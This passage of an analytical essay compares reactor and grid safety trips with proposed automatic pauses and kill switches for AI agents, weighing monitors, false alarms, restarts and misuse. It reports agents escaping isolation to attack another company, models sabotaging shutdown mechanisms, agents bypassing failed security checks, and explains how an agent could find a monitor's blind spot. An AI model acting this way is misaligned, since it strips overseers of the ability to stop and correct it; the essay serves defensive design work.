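or about once in 27,000 years. On 28 April 2025, all four of the reactors then running in Spain tripped within seconds of one another, because the grid they shared was collapsing.

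That blackout began when high voltage made other generators disconnect, most of them wind and solar plants, according to an October 2025 factual report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Over 2,500 MW was lost in about 20 seconds. Some of these plants had been helping hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and tripped more of them. Each disconnection protected that plant's equipment, but together they blacked out Spain and Portugal. The reactors did not start the blackout. They scrammed near the end, and their emergency diesel generators powered the cooling.

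In Florida, the loss of reactors contributed more directly to a blackout. On 26 February 2008, an engineer working on a faulty switch near Miami disabled two levels of protection against short circuits. A short circuit then lasted far longer than it should have, and the low voltage tripped both reactors at the Turkey Point plant. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the state lost about 4,300 MW of generation, including output from other power stations, and customers using 3,650 MW lost their supply. Automatic equipment disconnected many of those customers to keep demand from exceeding the remaining supply.

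It had to act quickly because the frequency of a grid drops as soon as supply falls short. The initial rate is

df/dt = ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

where ΔP is the lost power, f is the normal frequency, S is the total capacity of the spinning generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy of motion could supply that capacity. Take an isolated 50 Hz grid with S of 30,000 MW and H of 4 seconds (invented figures). Losing one 1,000 MW reactor lowers the frequency by about 0.2 Hz a second, so it takes nearly 5 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where many grids start to disconnect customers. Losing four takes it there in 1.2 seconds, before most other power stations can raise their output.

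The reactors at Turkey Point tripped correctly, because low voltage slows the coolant pumps. The scram on Thresher guarded against the same danger. Grid planners had wrongly assumed that reactors would trip independently, even though a single drop in voltage could trip them all.

Making reactors less sensitive to grid disturbances would help, but only as far as it can be done without putting the fuel at risk. Another approach is to disconnect a reactor from the grid without scramming it. During the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, nine American and seven Canadian reactors shut down. Four other Canadian reactors disconnected automatically and kept running at reduced power, so they could supply the grid again within hours. The reactors that had shut down took days to return, partly because of xenon, and Ontario remained short of electricity for over a week. The US-Canadian task force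 on the blackout found that the reactors had responded as expected and had not caused the blackout or spread it inappropriately.

The US Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in 2005. Some later standards set the range of voltage and frequency within which a generator's protection should not disconnect it. Others require reactor owners and grid operators to agree on what each plant needs. In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved rules that let wind and solar plants do more to control voltage. These measures reduce the chance of a shared trip, but any grid can still move outside the range its generators can tolerate.

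### How often trips do harm

Readers cannot tell from these accidents how often trips do harm compared with how often they prevent it, because investigators write long reports on trips that kill people, while a trip that prevents an explosion looks like an ordinary shutdown.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an industry has 1,000 trips a year, and that one in 500 prevents an accident and one in 5,000 causes one. In ten years, trips would prevent 20 accidents and cause two. Accident reports would describe the two but not the 20, so someone who read only those reports might conclude that trips are dangerous.

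Reliability figures have the opposite bias. At Turkey Point and Bellingham, the protection acted when its measurement crossed the limit, so both cases would count as successes in a tally of failures on demand. The valve closures at Fukushima would count at worst as a spurious trip. A trip could therefore have a very low PFDavg and still do more harm than good.

Risk models can compare the harm that trips prevent with the harm they cause, and for reactors the estimated benefit is much larger. But these models include only the harms that their developers thought of. Before 1986, a model of the RBMK based on its operating documents would have counted every completed scram as a safe shutdown.

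## Applying the precedent to automatic pauses of AI systems

Since 2025, researchers and lawmakers have proposed stopping AI systems in ways that resemble plant trips. Most of these proposals concern AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out with tools such as e-mail, databases or payment accounts. An automatic pause would cut off some or all of an agent's tools when a measured quantity crossed a limit, and a person would decide whether to restore them.

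### Proposals that borrow from plants

Gruetzemacher (2026) makes the most direct comparison in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, naming reactor scrams, stock-market halts and automatic grid disconnection as models for AI "circuit breakers". He would use them mainly for accidents, such as agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, he prefers steps that officials authorize one at a time and keep in force until they verify that the threat is gone. He also describes circuit breakers as designed for quick reset, which fits a market halt better than a scram because a reactor usually takes days to return to full power.

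Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares stopping an AI agent with stopping an escalator, a process plant and a railway. He examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none of the 40 specifies who may authorize a return to service. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but does not define that state.

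The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after a defined incident. Computer Weekly reports a proposed British power to turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency. Both powers are more like a manual scram button than an automatic trip, because a person would decide when to use them.

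Some software designs are more like a safety instrumented system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a "safe-stop protocol" with monitors and gates that are independent of the AI model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) adds a circuit breaker to agents that manage servers. In *OperAItor* (2026), AI agents run a simulated chemical plant under eleven protective interlocks that they cannot alter.

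| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | Who may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | Left open, because detection is outside his scope | Agents, data centres or networks, depending on severity | Left open, but systems restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A defined incident, then an official's order | An account, a pattern of use or the whole system | Left open |
| Perez | Serious and imminent harm, then an agency's order | Specified activity at computing, hosting and tool providers | Whoever the order names, once its conditions are met |
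| *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* | A prohibited action or an equally high risk | The action and, if necessary, the agent's tools | A person, whose approval goes into the incident record |
| *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | Repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals, or a change that does not help | The agent's handling of the incident | A person takes over the incident |
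| *OperAItor* | A simulated process variable reaches its threshold | Commands to the plant, and for six interlocks the whole run | An explicit reset request, once the variable has recovered |

The standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a related arrangement, in which conventional equipment guards a machine that AI controls. Their *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this use, as does the guidance planned in their *New Work Item Proposal* for a successor, TS 22440. According to ISO/IEC, voting on a draft of the third part of TS 22440, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

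*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a similar division of work. An AI system shows operators where leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, and a conventional controller runs the emergency shutdown, so a fault in the AI cannot disable the shutdown. This works well for physical equipment because engineers already know how to define its safe state.

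### The argument and its premises

Plants stop without consent but restart only with it, for the reasons given in the section on restarts. The corresponding claim about AI is that defenders, the people responsible for preventing harm from an AI system, may pause it automatically if people authorize the restart. The claim depends on seven premises:

1. A measurable quantity gives warning of the harm.
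2. Pausing brings the system to a safe state.
3. The pause reduces the danger in every condition in which it may act.
4. The pause is fast enough.
5. False pauses are tolerable.
6. The pause holds until someone has reviewed it.
7. Nobody exploits it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a shorter list of conditions for an off switch to work: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. It acknowledges that these conditions can be met, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures.

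### A quantity that gives warning

Gas pressure is a good warning sign in a furnace because it is physically linked to the hazard. An AI agent has no single quantity like this, but defenders can count deleted files, payments or refused requests.

They can also try to measure the agent's behavior, but results so far are mixed. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) tested rules that paused an agent when, for example, its "frustration" score reached 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also tested language models as judges of each action. According to its title, both approaches failed to time interventions. However, nobody had tuned the thresholds, so the result is stronger evidence against those particular rules than against measurement in general.

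A more basic problem is that many harmful actions look ordinary. An agent can leak a secret in one polite e-mail, or drift from its task in small steps that each seem reasonable. A numerical trigger will miss such cases.

Plant operators accept the same limitation, since each safety function covers only one hazard. Their trips also respond to the state of the process, regardless of what the controller is meant to do. Defenders can likewise put safeguards on the systems an AI agent acts on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains. A bank can hold unusual transfers without knowing whether a person or an agent ordered them.

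### What a pause leaves behind

A language model that isn't running produces nothing, so it has no equivalent of decay heat. The difficulty is that the agent's earlier actions can still have effects after it is stopped. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could stop an agent, from the model to the power supply, and different companies often control them. If only the model stops, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and if the program's server stops, the program can start again elsewhere. Neither kind of stop recalls messages or payments the agent has already sent.

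Some pauses do not even stop all work on the current task. Many agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) include a gate where a person must approve a sensitive action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that this gate paused only its own branch. A parallel branch could send an e-mail or take a payment while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. Every tested framework with such a gate had this software defect, which programmers can fix.

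An AI system that people depend on is harder to pause safely. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, doctors may find half of each patient's file in the wrong place. The best solution is to define the safe state separately for each function, as plants do. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* defines safe states by sector. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

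Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and first bringing the machine to a controlled stop. Similarly, an agent could finish or undo its current database change before it loses access. But a controlled stop relies on the agent's cooperation, so defenders also need a way to cut off its access immediately.

### Pauses that make matters worse

Chernobyl's positive scram effect shows that a protective action can increase the hazard. Pausing an AI system that is defending a network would help the attacker. Cutting off only one tool may also lead an agent to use a less safe one.

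*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested something close to this by making security checks fail while agents were working. The agents often carried on without the protection and frequently completed their tasks. In 68 runs, they continued even after a signature-checking tool returned a valid negative result. A de-energize-to-trip system would have stopped when the check failed. To make an agent do the same, defenders need a gate outside it that refuses every action when a check fails. Gruetzemacher likewise wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default.

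A fair objection is that nobody could list every condition in which a general-purpose agent might be working. The RBMK reactor was much simpler, and its designers misjudged the danger even after engineers had measured the fault. Removing all of an agent's tools at once can reduce the problem, because the effects are easier to predict than those of a partial restriction.

This does not help when the agent itself performs a protective task. Such an agent is more like an emergency diesel generator, and American plants bypass most of the generator's trips when the reactor may need its power. Defenders should probably not pause the agent automatically unless a replacement is ready.

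### Speed

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's files starts deleting the wrong ones, at 50 a second. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) A monitor trips after 500 deletions and takes 4 seconds to cut off the agent's access. The company loses

500 + 50 × 4 = 700 files

A gate that checks each deletion before it happens would limit the loss to 500. This is an advantage over plants, where a transmitter can measure a rise in pressure only after it has happened.

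Unlike a plant, a software company can often choose its process safety time. If deleted files stay recoverable for 24 hours, the company has a day to notice the mistake, even if its monitor is slow. Perez proposes such delays for selected actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles.

Detecting a problem may still take far longer than stopping the system. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing got around the barriers meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026) uses this delay to argue for the Kill Switch Act. But a power to order a shutdown would not have helped before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

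Hugging Face did better because it was monitoring its own systems. It stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. This supports the plant practice of stopping first and finding the cause later, although both people and software took part in the response.

### False pauses

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 would do serious damage. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would produce 9 useful pauses and about 1,000 false ones a day, so about 99% of its pauses would be false. If each damaging task would cost $10,000 and each false pause costs $20, the pauses are still worth having, because they save $90,000 a day and cost about $20,000.

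But if each review takes 10 minutes, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, who will see about 110 false pauses for every real one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how "approval fatigue" leads people to click "approve" by reflex. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse. Even a false pause that causes little disruption may therefore weaken the review that makes real pauses useful.

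*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes capping each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long. It also proposes slipping known errors into the queue to check that reviewers catch them, much as a proof test checks a valve. Plants reduced needless scrams mostly by fixing the equipment that caused them, and developers could likewise fix whatever keeps setting off the monitor.

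A false pause of a whole AI model is much more disruptive. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

People made that decision, and whether it was justified is still disputed. It also shows what happens when the only option is to shut down the whole line. Developers can make false pauses more tolerable by building, in advance, ways to stop a single account, tool or kind of request.

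### Holding the pause until someone reviews it

Latches are easy to write in software. In *OperAItor*, each interlock stays in force until its variable is back within a reset limit and it receives a reset request. But the interlocks read the true state of the simulated plant, so the simulation leaves out the sensor faults that can defeat a real trip. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes each human approval valid for one specific action and for a limited time.

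It is harder to decide what reviewers should establish before a restart. Perez points to aviation, where the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying. Fable 5 returned in stages, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass.

An AI failure may have no faulty part to replace, and the same model may handle the same task correctly the next time. If reviewers had to understand every failure fully, they might keep harmless systems paused for months or start approving restarts without knowing the cause. They could instead follow the Salem procedure, in which an unclear cause led to more investigation and a decision by a more senior manager. An agent could also restart in a form of Gruetzemacher's "safe mode", perhaps able to read files but not change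 them.

Good records would help reviewers too. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data when an official orders a stop. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes recording when the monitor detected a problem, when the gate blocked the action and when the system reached its safe state. Reviewers could use those times to check whether the pause was fast enough.

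There is still pressure to restart a paused AI system. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may be tempted to keep benefiting from an AI system when they should shut it down. DW objects that even the Kill Switch Act would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Plants have the same problem, so a regulator decides on the most serious restarts.

### Misuse of the pause

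Anyone who can trigger a pause can use it to cause trouble. Perez reports that one railway operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a year. He also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger its administrator rights after he changed his display name to match the owner's.

Checking the identity of anyone who sends a stop command would have prevented that, but it doesn't protect an automatic trigger, which needs no command. A competitor could flood a company's agent with requests that look dangerous until it pauses. Intruders could also tamper with the pause so that it never acts. The software that caused the Triton trips could have disabled a refinery's safety controllers in this way.

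The premise that nobody exploits the pause is therefore false if read literally, but the argument still holds if exploitation does less harm than the pause prevents. Narrow pauses help, because an attacker gains little by stopping one tool for ten minutes. It also makes sense to protect the restart more strongly than the stop, because a forged restart can bring back the danger, which is worse than the interruption a forged stop causes.

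### A hazard that can adapt

Plant engineers can average over demands because the demands, such as high gas pressure, do not depend on where the trip is weak. An AI agent might look for a way around its monitor, and this changes what a reliability figure means. Suppose a monitor recognizes 99 of the 100 ways in which an agent could copy secret data. The monitor misses 1% of attempts if the agent picks a way at random, but it misses every attempt if the agent searches for the unrecognized way, finds it and uses it.

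Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues that ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. He cautions that such tests are artificial and that models often suspect they are being tested. In a benchmark with more realistic situations, models misbehaved in about 16% of the cases about resisting shutdown. These results show that resistance can happen, but they do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

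The contrast with plants is real but easy to overstate, because people have long found ways around plant trips, as the workers who held up a latch with a coat hanger did. Engineers responded with locks, alarms and separate equipment. Defenders can use similar measures against an AI agent, because a language model only produces text, which ordinary software has to turn into actions. If defenders cancel the agent's password, the software can no longer use that account, whatever the model writes. This protection is weaker if the agent has found another password or persuaded a person to help.

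Gruetzemacher's division between automatic responses to accidents and authorized responses to opponents is useful but difficult to apply at the moment of stopping, because the first signs of an accident and of deliberate resistance may look the same. Like a scram, a pause that causes little disruption need not wait for a diagnosis. The distinction matters more for the restart. Repairing the fault may be enough after an accident, but after deliberate resistance reviewers also need to look for copies of the agent, stolen passwords and altered records.

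### Demands and failures that nobody has counted

AI has no record comparable to the records of trips and component tests that Eide and colleagues used to estimate how often scrams fail. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database. Nothing had stopped the AI system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 incidents and finds that what users can stop or undo depends on how a company has set up the agent as well as on the model.

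Both collections are useful for finding kinds of failure, but neither can give a probability of failure on demand, because there may be no incident to report when a pause works and nothing bad happens. The 80% figure is therefore not the rate at which pauses fail.

Defenders can make up for some of the missing data with tests. If a pause works in 300 independent tests in a row, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of similar demands. A plant might need decades to see 300 real demands on one trip, while a software company could run that many tests in an afternoon. But the results apply only to situations like the tested ones, and developers may replace the model within months. A gate that counts deletions should work the same way with the new model, but a monitor that relies on how the old model usually behaved may not.

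ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. These drills would test whether the companies can stop their systems and how well their customers cope, but not whether anyone would notice a dangerous system in time. Similarly, closing a valve by hand does not test the pressure transmitter.

Extra monitors, like extra transmitters, add less protection when a common cause can make them fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about layers of AI safety techniques. Two monitors built on the same language model are likely to share some weaknesses, and nobody has the field data to estimate how many.

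Failure data in robotics can be uneven. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a dangerous failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the logic of a conventional emergency stop, but warns that the figures for this equipment do not cover the robot's reaction. A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone even if the sensor and logic worked perfectly.

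### How far the precedent goes

The strongest support for automatic pauses is that a plant's owner and regulator agree on the setpoint beforehand, so nobody has to approve a scram as it happens. A company that uses an AI agent could likewise agree with its suppliers on what triggers a pause, who carries it out and who may end it. This would fill part of the gap that Perez found in cases where a stop was possible but absent. Among those cases, nobody had the authority to act in most that involved false or biased information, while the technical means were missing in most that involved physical harm or agents.

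Other writers use the nuclear comparison more loosely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that papers on domestic AI regulation are quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety, but the lessons it lists concern risk thresholds, liability and incident reports. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites control rods and emergency cooling, and argues that better safeguards could have helped prevent Chernobyl. Better rods could have helped, but Unit 4's existing rods were also safeguards, and they probably started the explosion.

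*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws almost the opposite lesson from Chernobyl, that adding safety devices to an unsafe design is not enough and that developers should build human values into a model from the start of training. The repairs to the remaining RBMKs only partly support this, because they made the rods faster as well as the core less dangerous. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* takes a middle position, that several layers of protection are helpful but probably not enough on their own, because they focus on accidents and malfunctions.

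The precedent is most misleading for very large shutdowns. A pause that removes one agent's access to one database can meet most of the premises reasonably well. Automatically disconnecting a country's data centres has no obvious safe state, because it would stop hospitals, banks and perhaps the systems that defenders were using to respond. A false alarm could itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher also considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for widespread infrastructure shutdowns because of the damage from false alarms, although he does not rule them out, with extreme thresholds, if people can no longer respond in any other way.
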